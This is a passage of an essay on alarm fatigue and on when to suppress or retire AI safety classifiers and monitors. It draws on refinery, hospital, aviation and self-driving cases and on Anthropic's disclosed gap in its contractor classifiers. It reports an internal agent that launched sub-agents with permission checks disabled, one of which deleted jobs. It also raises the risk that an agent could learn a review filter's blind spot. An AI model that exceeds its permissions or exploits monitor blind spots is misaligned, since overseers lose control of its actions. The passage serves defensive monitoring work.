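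Automatic demotion also needs more evidence when harm is rare. Suppose a reader labels 400 of the monitor's flags and finds none harmful. By the rule of three, the true share of harmful flags could still be as high as 0.75%, in which case the monitor would avert about $37 of harm per flag. Showing that the share is below the break-even point of 0.1% would take 3,000 labelled flags, none of them harmful. For spam, an operator can reasonably have the monitor switch automatically to logging as soon as it breaches the ceiling. For a severe harm, a breach should trigger a review by a fixed date, and the monitor should keep running until the review ends.

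The owner and the trial period carry over to classifiers almost unchanged, though for severe harms an older safeguard has to stay on while the new classifier runs in shadow mode. Microsoft releases a test from quarantine after it has been stable for a while, but a demoted classifier may raise fewer alarms because attackers have learned to avoid it. It should return only after it has caught planted attacks that include recent evasion methods.

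## Reviewing a whole set of alarms in hospitals and industrial plants

A removal rule applies to one check at a time, but reviewers have to read the flags from all of them. Suppose a company's monitors raise 10,000 flags a week. Staff have 300 hours to review them, enough for 3,600 flags at five minutes each, and choose which to read at random. If reading a flag averts $44 in losses on average, they avert about $158,000 a week. The company adds a monitor that raises 500 flags a week, each averting $20 in losses if read. The new monitor passes the test for a single monitor because a flag costs only $5 to read. But its flags take review time from more valuable ones, and the losses averted fall to about $154,000 a week.

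Ranking the flags would help, but scores from different monitors aren't on the same scale, so a 0.9 from a spam classifier may matter less than a 0.6 from a biology classifier. Chemical plants and hospitals also have many alarms and few people to handle them, and some deal with this by reviewing all their alarms together.

### Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the control-room operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds on average. The investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of the failings because it made the operators' response less effective.

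The alarms were one of several causes of the explosion. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the control screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, but an operator with 2.4 seconds per alarm has little chance of working out that a valve reading is wrong.

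The *Milford Haven Incident Summary* by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes from the accident that plants should document the response each alarm requires and limit the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. The total needs a limit because even accurate alarms can flood the operator. One disturbance can push dozens of measurements past their alarm thresholds within minutes.

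Two documents now guide this work in the process industries. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of the guide engineers call EEMUA 191, after the British users' association that publishes it. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. According to IChemE's *Alarm Management Practical Guide* (2021), one EEMUA target is for fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods to contain more than 10 alarms. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 alarms per ten minutes.

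That target limits peaks in the number of alarms, which a weekly average would hide. An AI company should also count flags in its busiest hours, since a jailbreak that spreads online could set off several monitors in thousands of conversations in one afternoon. Reviewers would then be most overloaded when the share of real attacks was highest.

### Alarm rationalisation step by step

Engineers begin by writing an "alarm philosophy", which sets out the criteria every alarm must meet. They then compare each existing or proposed alarm with those criteria, a process called rationalisation. If the alarm qualifies, they record its setpoint (the threshold), cause, consequence and operator action, as ISA describes. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* gives the steps in order. For a drum that collects liquid on its way to a refinery's flare, they work roughly as follows.

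1. Check that it is an alarm. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that a pump has started as planned requires nothing, so it belongs in a log.
2. Work out the consequence of doing nothing. Here the drum overfills and liquid enters the pipe to the flare.
3. Write down the cause, how to confirm it and what to do. Liquid may be entering the drum faster than the pump removes it. The operator checks a second gauge and starts the spare pump.
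4. Estimate how long the response takes. Suppose the operator needs 5 minutes to notice and confirm the problem and 10 to get the pump working, or 15 in all.
5. Assign a priority, so that operators know which alarm to deal with first, and a class, which determines administrative requirements such as testing.
6. Set the limit. If the level can rise by two percentage points a minute, the alarm has to sound when the drum is no more than 70% full.

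The alarm limit is set late in the process because it depends on the response time. An AI company reverses this order if it picks a threshold to meet a target false-positive rate and only then decides who will read the flags. Suppose an agent can copy a customer database in 20 minutes, and reviewers take 30 minutes to reach a new flag. Unless the monitor fires at least 10 minutes before the copying starts, the reviewer will see the flag too late to stop it, however accurate the flag is. The monitor should pause the agent automatically, or the company should treat its flags as records for a later investigation.

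The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of about ten, and that organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. Operators learn about the plant partly from alarms they never act on, so a company that removes these alarms has to supply the same information another way, such as on an overview screen. The Milford Haven operators had no such screen.

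There is less evidence on outcomes than on method. *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, by Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, reports that a Solvay Novecare chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, reduced downtime and improved safety after an alarm overhaul based on ISA-18.2. Operators there also became more likely to suggest further improvements. This is one plant's success, and the article was published by ISA, which also publishes the standard. People at a plant whose overhaul failed would be less likely to write about it.

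### Shelving, suppression by design and removal

Plants can silence an alarm in several ways, and these differ mainly in who decides and how the alarm comes back.

| | What happens | How it ends | Example in a plant | Equivalent for an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | An operator silences an alarm for a limited time | The alarm returns automatically | A faulty sensor keeps triggering an alarm until someone repairs it | A reviewer mutes flags from a customer's announced security test for one day |
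| Suppression by design | Engineers write logic that silences an alarm under set conditions | The alarm returns when the conditions end | A low-flow alarm stays silent while the pump is switched off | Flags from the company's own red-team accounts skip the review queue |
| Removal | The plant deletes an alarm after a formal review | The alarm returns only if somebody reinstates it | Two alarms have the same cause and require the same action | The company retires a monitor |

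Shelving lets an operator deal with a nuisance alarm without waiting for a committee. But an operator who shelves the same alarm at the start of every shift has removed it without a review. EEMUA's targets, as IChemE lists them, therefore allow fewer than 30 shelved alarms and no unauthorised suppressions. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), alarm settings that change from one operator to the next are a sign that the plant has no working procedure for controlling changes.

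Suppression by design depends on the logic correctly identifying the conditions. In a plant, a false signal that the pump is off would silence a low-flow alarm that the operator needed. For an AI monitor, the condition may be something an attacker can imitate or steal, such as a red-team account. The company should keep recording the silenced flags and have someone read a random sample of them. This takes little effort and shows whether the exemption is still appropriate.

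### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts in its patient-record system in 2020. They fired 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of those interrupted someone's work. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all firings and 9.1% of the interruptive ones. The hospital recruited its own clinicians and analysts to review the alerts in a programme called Clickbusters, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*.

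The organisers sorted the targeted alerts into 141 groups and ranked them by burden, which they calculated as total firings plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians overrode. The flu-vaccination group fired 39,740 times and had 6,681 such overrides, so its score was 106,550. Each participant then picked an alert and worked through ten steps. They read its logic, acceptance figures and history, looked at a random sample of firings, contacted the people who received the alert most often, and checked whether the medical evidence still supported it. Before improving an alert, they had to ask whether the hospital needed it at all. They discussed any change with the affected departments, tested it, and monitored the alert after release.

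In two rounds of about three months each, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, changed 42 and switched off 10. Weekly alert firings fell by 71,227. More than half of that reduction, 40,813 firings, came from one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, which a primary-care doctor with no certification in building alerts had chosen to review. The other 83 reviews removed about 6% of the hospital's weekly firings. An AI company may find the same pattern. If so, reviewing the most burdensome monitors first would quickly yield most of the benefit.

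McCoy and colleagues report an overall fall of 15.43%, but they added the percentages for two rounds that had different baselines. Measured against the original 488,425 firings, the fall is 14.6%. They also call each avoided firing a "click", although most firings before the programme didn't interrupt anyone. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes all 71,227 avoided firings as interruptive, which can't be right because the hospital had only 42,982 interruptive firings a week to begin with. The researchers adjusted for other changes during the pandemic by checking how much the unmodified alerts had fallen over the same period.

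One aim of Clickbusters was to improve safety, but the study counted how often alerts fired and didn't measure harm to patients. If one of the ten alerts that participants switched off had been preventing a serious error every few months, the published analysis wouldn't show it. The hospital also gave no award specifically for finding a case that a changed alert had missed, though it gave one for the most clicks removed, and participants earned points for analysing, designing, building and evaluating a change.

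Some of the best changes moved information instead of deleting it. One participant replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart, so the doctor still sees the warning but no longer has to dismiss it.

### Boston's cardiac monitors

Boston Medical Center changed the default settings of heart monitors on a cardiac unit in a six-week pilot. Deborah Whalen, a cardiology nurse practitioner there, and her colleagues published the results in 2014. The monitors had "warning" alarms, some of which reset themselves, and "crisis" alarms, which required a nurse to act immediately. The team found this arrangement seriously flawed because only warning alarms had preceded life-threatening disturbances of heart rhythm (Linson, 2014, *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*).

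The team used records of alarms and staff responses to find which alarms sounded most often before real emergencies, and raised those to crisis level. It reduced or eliminated the self-resetting sounds because nurses didn't need to act on them, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The staff also widened the default heart-rate limits and adjusted settings for individual patients. AMN Healthcare mentions one new crisis limit, a heart rate below 45 beats a minute.

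Audible alarms in a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center fell from 87,823 a week, nearly nine a minute, to 9,967, about one a minute, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*. The hospital bought no new equipment and later extended the approach to all 10 of its medical-surgical units. It also made the remaining alarms harder to ignore. The two changes probably depended on each other, because nurses couldn't have responded immediately to nine alarms a minute.

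Unlike Vanderbilt, Boston reported on harm, and staff attributed no adverse events to the changes. But the six-week pilot was too short to show that the changes were safe. By the rule of three, seeing no events in that time is compatible with a true rate as high as three every six weeks, or 26 a year. If the new settings had caused one extra serious event a year on that unit, the pilot would have had only about an 11% chance of including it. Such events are rare even nationally. Boston magazine's *Boston Medical Center Is Ahead of the Curve on Alarm Fatigue* cites a count of 80 alarm-related deaths in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012, about 23 a year. The pilot's result also depended on staff recognising that an alarm setting had contributed to an event, which is difficult when the alarm didn't sound.

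Following ten units for a year would be a much better test, since one extra event per unit would add up to about ten events. *Effect of a Nurse-Managed Telemetry Discontinuation Protocol on Monitoring Duration* (Perrin, Ernst and colleagues, 2016) included adverse events among the outcomes when nurses began to stop heart monitoring for patients who no longer needed it. The study compared six months of data with an earlier period. That is longer than Boston's pilot, but if a change causes one extra event a year on average, there is still about a 61% chance of seeing no extra events in six months.

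Other hospitals have had less success with monitor settings. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit that tightened some limits, loosened others, delayed some alarms and retrained its nurses, but this wasn't enough to improve alarm fatigue. The unit switched off its alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because its irregular-heart-rate alarm also covered it. Boston had added an audible alarm for the same condition. Both decisions can be right, because whether an alarm is redundant depends on which other alarms are in use.

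A small change to an alarm limit may not reduce alarms. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* describes one patient whose low heart rate limit staff lowered from 50 beats a minute to 48 after two alarms. Another 41 alarms sounded over the next 2.6 hours, many of them because the heart rate was just under 48. Across the patients studied, the median was 0.46 alarms an hour before the first adjustment and 0.65 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI classifiers can have the same problem when one customer's harmless text always scores just above the threshold. An engineer should check how the false flags' scores are distributed before changing a threshold.

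### A sepsis alarm that was noisy and missed most cases

A noisy alarm can also miss what it is looking for, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. The model, made by the patient-records software company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

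At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Habib (2021) repeats both figures in an accompanying editorial. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 23 of them and missed 47. It also flagged about 158 patients who didn't have sepsis.

A different threshold couldn't have fixed this. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. Raising the threshold would have missed more patients with sepsis, and lowering it would have added many false alerts. The model also added little to what staff already noticed. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model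 falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as writing that it "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes and was imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with areas under the curve from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

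Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently after the switch, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. When both were set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

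The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. The threshold that gave 60% detection ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower detection there to about 42%.

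In a simulation, silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make them more accurate. The study wasn't designed to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the new version prevents them. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### A review sheet for AI monitors

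An AI company can combine these practices in one table with a row for each monitor. The example below covers five invented monitors. "Overlap" is the share of a monitor's correct flags in the last three months that another monitor also raised.

| Monitor | Flags a week | Overlap | Action expected | Owner | Last useful flag | Safeguard behind it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | 4,000 | 97% | Limit the account | Abuse team | Yesterday | Email providers' filters | Retire |
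| Phishing pages | 1,200 | 20% | Suspend the account | Abuse team | Last week | None | Keep |
| Agent deleting files | 2,500 | 0% | Stop the agent, but staff read flags the next day | Agent team | Last month | Backups | Pause the agent automatically, if tests show few false pauses |
| Hidden instructions in web pages | 900 | Unknown | None written down | Left the company | None on record | The model's own training | Log only, while a new owner tests it |
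| Pathogen design | 300 | No real catches yet | Suspend the account and call a specialist | Biosecurity team | A planted test in September | The model's own refusals | Keep and test again |

These monitors raise 8,900 flags a week, which would take about 740 hours to read. After the review, staff have 1,500 flags a week to check, or 125 hours of reading. The agent monitor still raises flags, but they interrupt users instead of reviewers, so the company has to weigh those interruptions before it makes the change.

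The company retires the spam monitor, even though it produced a useful flag yesterday, because other monitors catch almost everything it does. It keeps the pathogen monitor, which has never caught a real case, because the harm is severe and a planted test shows that the monitor works. The date of the last useful flag should therefore prompt a review of a monitor, but should never be the only basis for keeping or retiring it.

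The column for the safeguard behind each monitor is the easiest to fill in too optimistically. Digital Refining's *Demystifying Alarm Management Standards* warns that some plants count an alarm as a layer of protection but underestimate the chance that the operator will fail to respond, especially where there are too many alarms. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a year and a relief valve fails to contain it one time in 100. If operators miss one alarm in ten, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years. If they are overloaded and miss half, it should happen about once in 200 years. An AI company that lists human review as a safeguard should enter the rate at which its reviewers catch planted cases.

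Two monitors may also name each other as the safeguard, so the team has to update the remaining rows after each removal.

Somebody has to keep the sheet current. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted to help maintain and retire alerts as well as develop them. Vanderbilt reviews each alert once or twice a year. Organisers spent about six weeks preparing its first Clickbusters round, and participants spent from two hours to more than 20 on their reviews. An AI company would also need to review a monitor whenever it releases a new model or removes a safeguard that the sheet lists as a backup for that monitor.

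## Accidents and near misses after alarms were suppressed

Engineers who suppress a plant alarm by design know which alarm is silent and what will turn it back on. Other organisations have silenced warnings less carefully, and accidents followed that the warnings might have prevented. The best-known cases are an airliner crash on Guam, a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, with no known victims.

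### Korean Air 801 at Guam

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into Nimitz Hill while approaching the airport on the US island of Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, an accident summary from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides pilots down at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew had to control their descent without it.

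The FAA's radar system on Guam had another safeguard, the minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an approaching aircraft drops too low so that they can radio the crew. On Guam it also produced numerous nuisance alerts. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the accident investigation, records that settings prepared on the island in March 1993 restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, less than 4% of the area inside the ring's outer edge. Guam is only about 30 miles long, so the ring lay over open sea, and the system could no longer warn controllers that an aircraft was about to hit the island.

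Investigators discovered this when they examined the radar facility after the crash. The chronology concludes that the setting was "neither a fluke nor a malfunction" and that its purpose was to get rid of the nuisance alerts. FlightGlobal described it as a software error, which is how a deliberate setting can look to anyone who doesn't know the reason for it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the captain for failing to brief and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members for failing to check what he was doing. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning and by failing to manage the system adequately. Of these two failings, the FAA's own summary mentions only the inhibition, which it attributes to "reliability concerns". The management failure matters because more than four years passed between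 the new settings and the crash, and somebody could have corrected them at any time.

FlightGlobal reports that investigators said the faulty system didn't cause the crash but could have helped prevent it. That seems fair, because an alert would have worked only if several people had responded to it. If the alert had a 90% chance of sounding in time, the controller an 80% chance of passing it on quickly, and the crew a 70% chance of climbing, the chance of preventing the crash would have been about 50%.

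If the FAA had silenced alerts only along the approach path, Korean Air 801 might still have had no protection. The nuisance alerts probably came from aircraft descending normally towards the runway, and that is also where a crew is most likely to hit a hill by mistake. Lowering the height at which the alert fired on that path would have been safer. An operator of a biology classifier has the same problem if virology questions cause most of the false flags, since exempting virology would remove protection where it is most needed.

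### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car as a modified Volvo fitted with a driving system that Uber was still developing. A human driver sat at the wheel to take over when necessary.

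In this case, a false alarm could be dangerous in itself, unlike a false flag in a reviewer's queue. If the car braked hard for an obstacle that wasn't there, another car could run into it from behind. Uber's engineers added a feature called "action suppression", which delayed any planned braking by one second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

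The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which might have served as a backup, but Uber had disabled it whenever the computer was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018), emergency braking was kept off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

A car travelling at 40 miles an hour covers about 18 metres during a one-second delay. If it braked hard for that second instead, slowing by 7 metres per second, its speed would fall to about 24 miles an hour and it would lose more than 60% of its kinetic energy. Nobody can say whether braking would have saved Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum says only that, when the suppression began, the car could still have reduced the force of the impact.

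That left braking to the human driver. A video shows the driver looking down just before the collision, and the driver started braking only after the car had hit Herzberg. The preliminary report says Uber hadn't designed the system to alert the driver, but IEEE Spectrum says it sounded an alert as it suppressed the braking. Even if it did, a driver relying on the alert would have had about a second to look up, understand the danger and brake, and most people need about that long just to react.

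Uber had made both changes itself and could give a reason for each. Its mistake was to rely on a person to do in a second what it had stopped two automatic systems from doing. The preliminary report didn't determine fault. IEEE Spectrum criticized a lax attitude to safety, which is a broader problem than the braking delay.

### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

The evidence about Deepwater Horizon is weaker because it rests largely on one witness. The rig, which Transocean owned and operated under contract to BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 men. Three months later its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified to a federal panel about the alarm meant to warn the crew of fire, explosive gas and toxic gas.

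WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports Williams's account that the sensors were working and sent their readings to a computer screen, but that somebody had disabled the alarm's sounds and lights. When he asked about this in 2009, he was told that the company "didn't want people looking up at 3 a.m. to a false alarm". PBS reports that he testified the alarm had been "inhibited" for a year before the explosion.

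If Williams is right, the people who could have reversed the decision knew about it. Beahm quotes him as saying the explanation came from the offshore installation manager, who is in charge of a rig, and the staff below. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says Williams reported the setting to his supervisors, who told him the orders were to leave it alone.

Williams thought a fully working alarm would probably have sounded before the explosion. Fox News reports that the crew had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers instead. We can't tell from either point how many people an earlier warning would have saved, because that depends on how long before the explosion it came and where the men were.

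Transocean disputed the testimony, supplying statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms and part of an inspection report from that April, which found no gas detectors faulty or inhibited. The inspection result doesn't contradict Williams, who also said the detectors were on. His complaint was about the sounds and lights that should follow a detection. The crew statements might contradict him if they describe the general alarm sounding automatically before the explosion, but not if the crew heard a local alarm or one that somebody set off by hand.

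The testimony should carry less weight than the NTSB's finding about Guam because Transocean, the rig's owner, disputes it. Transocean did have a motive to contest it, since the company faced lawsuits over the disaster.

The setting Williams described resembles a classifier that an operator has switched to logging only. The information still exists, but it protects people only if someone looks at the screen in time and acts. A rig could avoid waking the crew for most false alarms by sounding each alarm first in a staffed control room, and then everywhere unless the person on watch cancels it within a minute. A real alarm would still wake the crew if that person was absent or distracted.

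### Anthropic's contractor platforms

Outside vendors supply the people who talk with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any of these conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

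According to The Next Web, a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched the classifiers off for the contractors as well. False positives were not the reported cause, but a noisy classifier could be switched off in the same way if an exemption given to one group reached another.

The setting stopped the logging as well as the blocking, so no flag reached a reviewer. Anthropic could find what it had missed only by searching the raw transcripts, which it had fortunately kept. In the search described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 62 came from neither internal teams nor red-teaming, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in them.

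Anthropic had little else protecting these conversations besides the models' refusals. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many couldn't have screened out even someone seeking a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026. A red-teaming role would have been especially useful to them because questions about weapons would have seemed normal.

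Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack. One reason, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks, whereas most of these conversations were short. This is only partly reassuring, because somebody could have spread a project over dozens of short conversations, none of which looked alarming alone. The 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, or about 240 a month. Searching each person's conversations together would be a better check for such projects than searching one transcript at a time.

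Counting flags might have revealed the gap much earlier. Even if the classifiers flagged only one exchange in 100,000, a fiftieth of the rate in Anthropic's shadow test of its newer system, these platforms should have produced about 1,330 flags over the eleven months, or nearly 30 a week, but none were recorded. Zero flags from a large source of traffic more likely mean that the monitor is off than that all the traffic is harmless.

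Instead, Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 while the gap was still open. Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in that report, and has since revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that this is the right worry and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

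Another incident in the August report did cause damage, though only inside the company. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started further agents with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic wasn't monitoring any of them. One deleted a large number of computing jobs, which staff discovered when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

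Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of agents powered by its frontier models, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Those controls would address what happened on the cluster, where somebody inherited an exemption without noticing.

### The faults they share

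The four main cases have much in common, but not every fault appears in each of them.

| Fault | Guam | Tempe | Deepwater Horizon (Williams's account) | Anthropic's contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression wider than it needed to be | Nearly all of Guam's airspace | All planned braking, whatever the obstacle | Day and night, to avoid waking people at night | About 50,000 outsiders, under a setting for internal use |
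| No adequate substitute | Controllers had to notice low aircraft themselves | One driver, who was looking down | A computer screen and loudspeakers | Vetting by vendors, and the models' own refusals |
| Log lost with the warning | Yes, the system generated almost no alerts | No, investigators could reconstruct the delay | No, the sensors still fed a screen | Yes, nothing recorded the flags |
| No end date | Over four years from settings to crash | A standing part of the design | A year | Eleven months |
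| No record that reached the right people | Investigators found the setting after the crash | No, Uber knew of both changes | Williams came across it himself | The February risk assessment missed it |

A narrow exemption can remove many false flags while missing few harmful conversations. Suppose one customer's software causes 6,000 of the 9,999 false flags in the running example, but the customer accounts for only 1% of the harmful conversations. Muting flags for that customer removes 60% of the false flags and misses about one of the 90 harmful conversations the classifier would have caught. Turning the classifier off removes all the false flags but misses all 90. Muting a single customer would still be unwise if an attacker could easily take over the account.

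In Guam, Tempe and, on Williams's account, the Gulf, the main backup was the same people the false alarms had been bothering. Silencing the alarms made their work easier but made it more important for them to notice rare dangers unaided. An operator should measure how often people notice such dangers before relying on them to do so.

Losing a classifier's log makes every other fault harder to find. A classifier that stops blocking but continues to log is in effect running in shadow mode, and its owner can still count the dangerous requests that get through. If the log stops too, people can easily mistake the lack of flags for safety, so blocking and logging need separate switches. Anthropic had a similar problem with filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data. According to thezvi, they were misconfigured and removed nothing for several generations of models before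 anyone noticed.

An exemption that is fairly safe when granted can become dangerous even if nobody changes it. Anthropic's models became much more capable between May 2025 and April 2026, so each month without the classifiers was riskier than the last. Near the end of that period, a few contractors obtained an access key through a flaw in a data-collection platform. The key let them use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks with no biology classifiers blocking their requests. If the exemption had expired with each new model release, someone would have had to decide whether to renew it.

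A record helps only if it reaches the people who rely on the alarm. On Deepwater Horizon, the supervisors apparently knew about the setting, but a sleeping crew member who expected a siren may not have. An AI company should likewise report every exemption to the team that writes its risk assessments, as well as to the engineers who maintain the classifier.

### Suppressions that nobody investigates

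Accident reports are a poor guide to how often suppressing an alarm causes harm. Investigators examined the settings of Guam's low-altitude warning because an aircraft had crashed there. If another airport silenced its warning and no aircraft ever flew too low, accident investigators would have had no reason to look. A collection of accident cases therefore consists almost entirely of harmful suppressions.

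The same bias affects the list of shared faults. Suppose organisations suppress 1,000 alarms, 900 of them with no end date, and ten of the suppressions contribute to accidents, nine of them with no end date. The accident rate is then 1% with or without an end date, but someone who studied only the accidents would see that nine out of ten lacked one. From the accident cases alone, we can't tell whether a fault contributes to accidents or is just common. The faults are still worth fixing, because in these cases we can trace how they removed protection or delayed its return, and an end date takes almost no effort to add.

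After the Guam crash, the FAA ordered a check of altitude-warning systems in the United States. Inspectors examined 191 systems and found software errors at three airports, or 1.6%, according to FlightGlobal. This is the closest thing to an unbiased sample, and it gives a rough idea of how common such errors were. It doesn't show how many of them would eventually have contributed to an accident, and it may be that none would have.

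Reporting is selective too. The Next Web notes that Anthropic disclosed its failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps, and that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may still have gaps. Judging AI companies by the number of failures they disclose would make those that look hardest and publish most appear the least safe.

Hindsight also makes the decision to suppress an alarm look worse than it was. Richard Nagareda, a law professor whom PBS quotes on the Deepwater Horizon lawsuits, said that once plaintiffs can point to something a company could have done, they can appeal to the idea that any disaster must have been preventable. It is fairer to judge the decision only by what people could have known when they made it.

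Guam's settings look bad even by that test. Suppose experts in 1993 had put the annual chance of such a crash at one in 1,000, and the chance that a working alert would prevent it at one half. With 228 deaths at stake, the alert would save an average of about 0.11 lives a year, worth about $1.1 million at $10 million per life. Nuisance alerts that took up 100 hours of controllers' time a year would cost far less. Switching off nearly all the alerts would make sense only if they were distracting controllers from something more dangerous.

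Leaving every alarm on can also contribute to an accident. Investigators at Milford Haven blamed the flood of alarms for weakening the operators' response. The Boston cardiac unit silenced most of its alarms with no reported harm, though only in a short pilot. The Guam and Tempe accidents therefore don't show that it is always safer to leave a noisy alarm alone.

Operators can test whether suppressing false alarms also hides real ones before an accident happens. Anthropic uses monitors to look for harmful actions by AI agents inside the company, and a second stage filters out common false positives before staff read about 50 cases a week. Thezvi reports that in Anthropic's tests this stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives.

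A second stage that discards some true cases may still be worthwhile. If the first stage raises 10,000 flags, 20 of them true, and the second stage keeps 8 true flags and 54 false ones, staff who read all 62 find 8 true cases. If they instead read 62 of the original 10,000 at random, they would find a true case about one time in eight. Thezvi worries that the 12 discarded true cases may not be a random selection. If the filter consistently discards one kind of harmful action, an agent that learned the pattern could repeat that action without any reviewer seeing it. Anthropic can look for such a pattern because it tested the filter on known cases and still has the ones it discarded.

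## Making the change and checking what is now missed

Like Anthropic with its filter, an operator who loosens a classifier needs known cases to test it on and a record of what it no longer flags. A drop in the number of flags alone won't show what the new version misses.

Suppose the million conversations in the running example are one month's traffic, and engineers have retrained the classifier so that it raises 85% fewer flags. Monthly flags fall from 10,089 to about 1,513. The old classifier flags about 8,576 conversations that the new one doesn't.

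### Setting the acceptable loss first

The operator should write down the expected gain and the largest acceptable loss before anyone sees a test result, because people who have seen the result may be tempted to accept whatever loss it shows. At $5 a flag, 8,576 fewer flags save about $43,000 a month. If each lost catch costs $5,000 and no other safeguard would make that catch, the change costs more than it saves once the new classifier loses nine of the 90 catches, so the limit is eight. For a severe harm, where nobody can price a miss, the operator might instead require that the new classifier lose no catches from a fixed set of the most dangerous requests.

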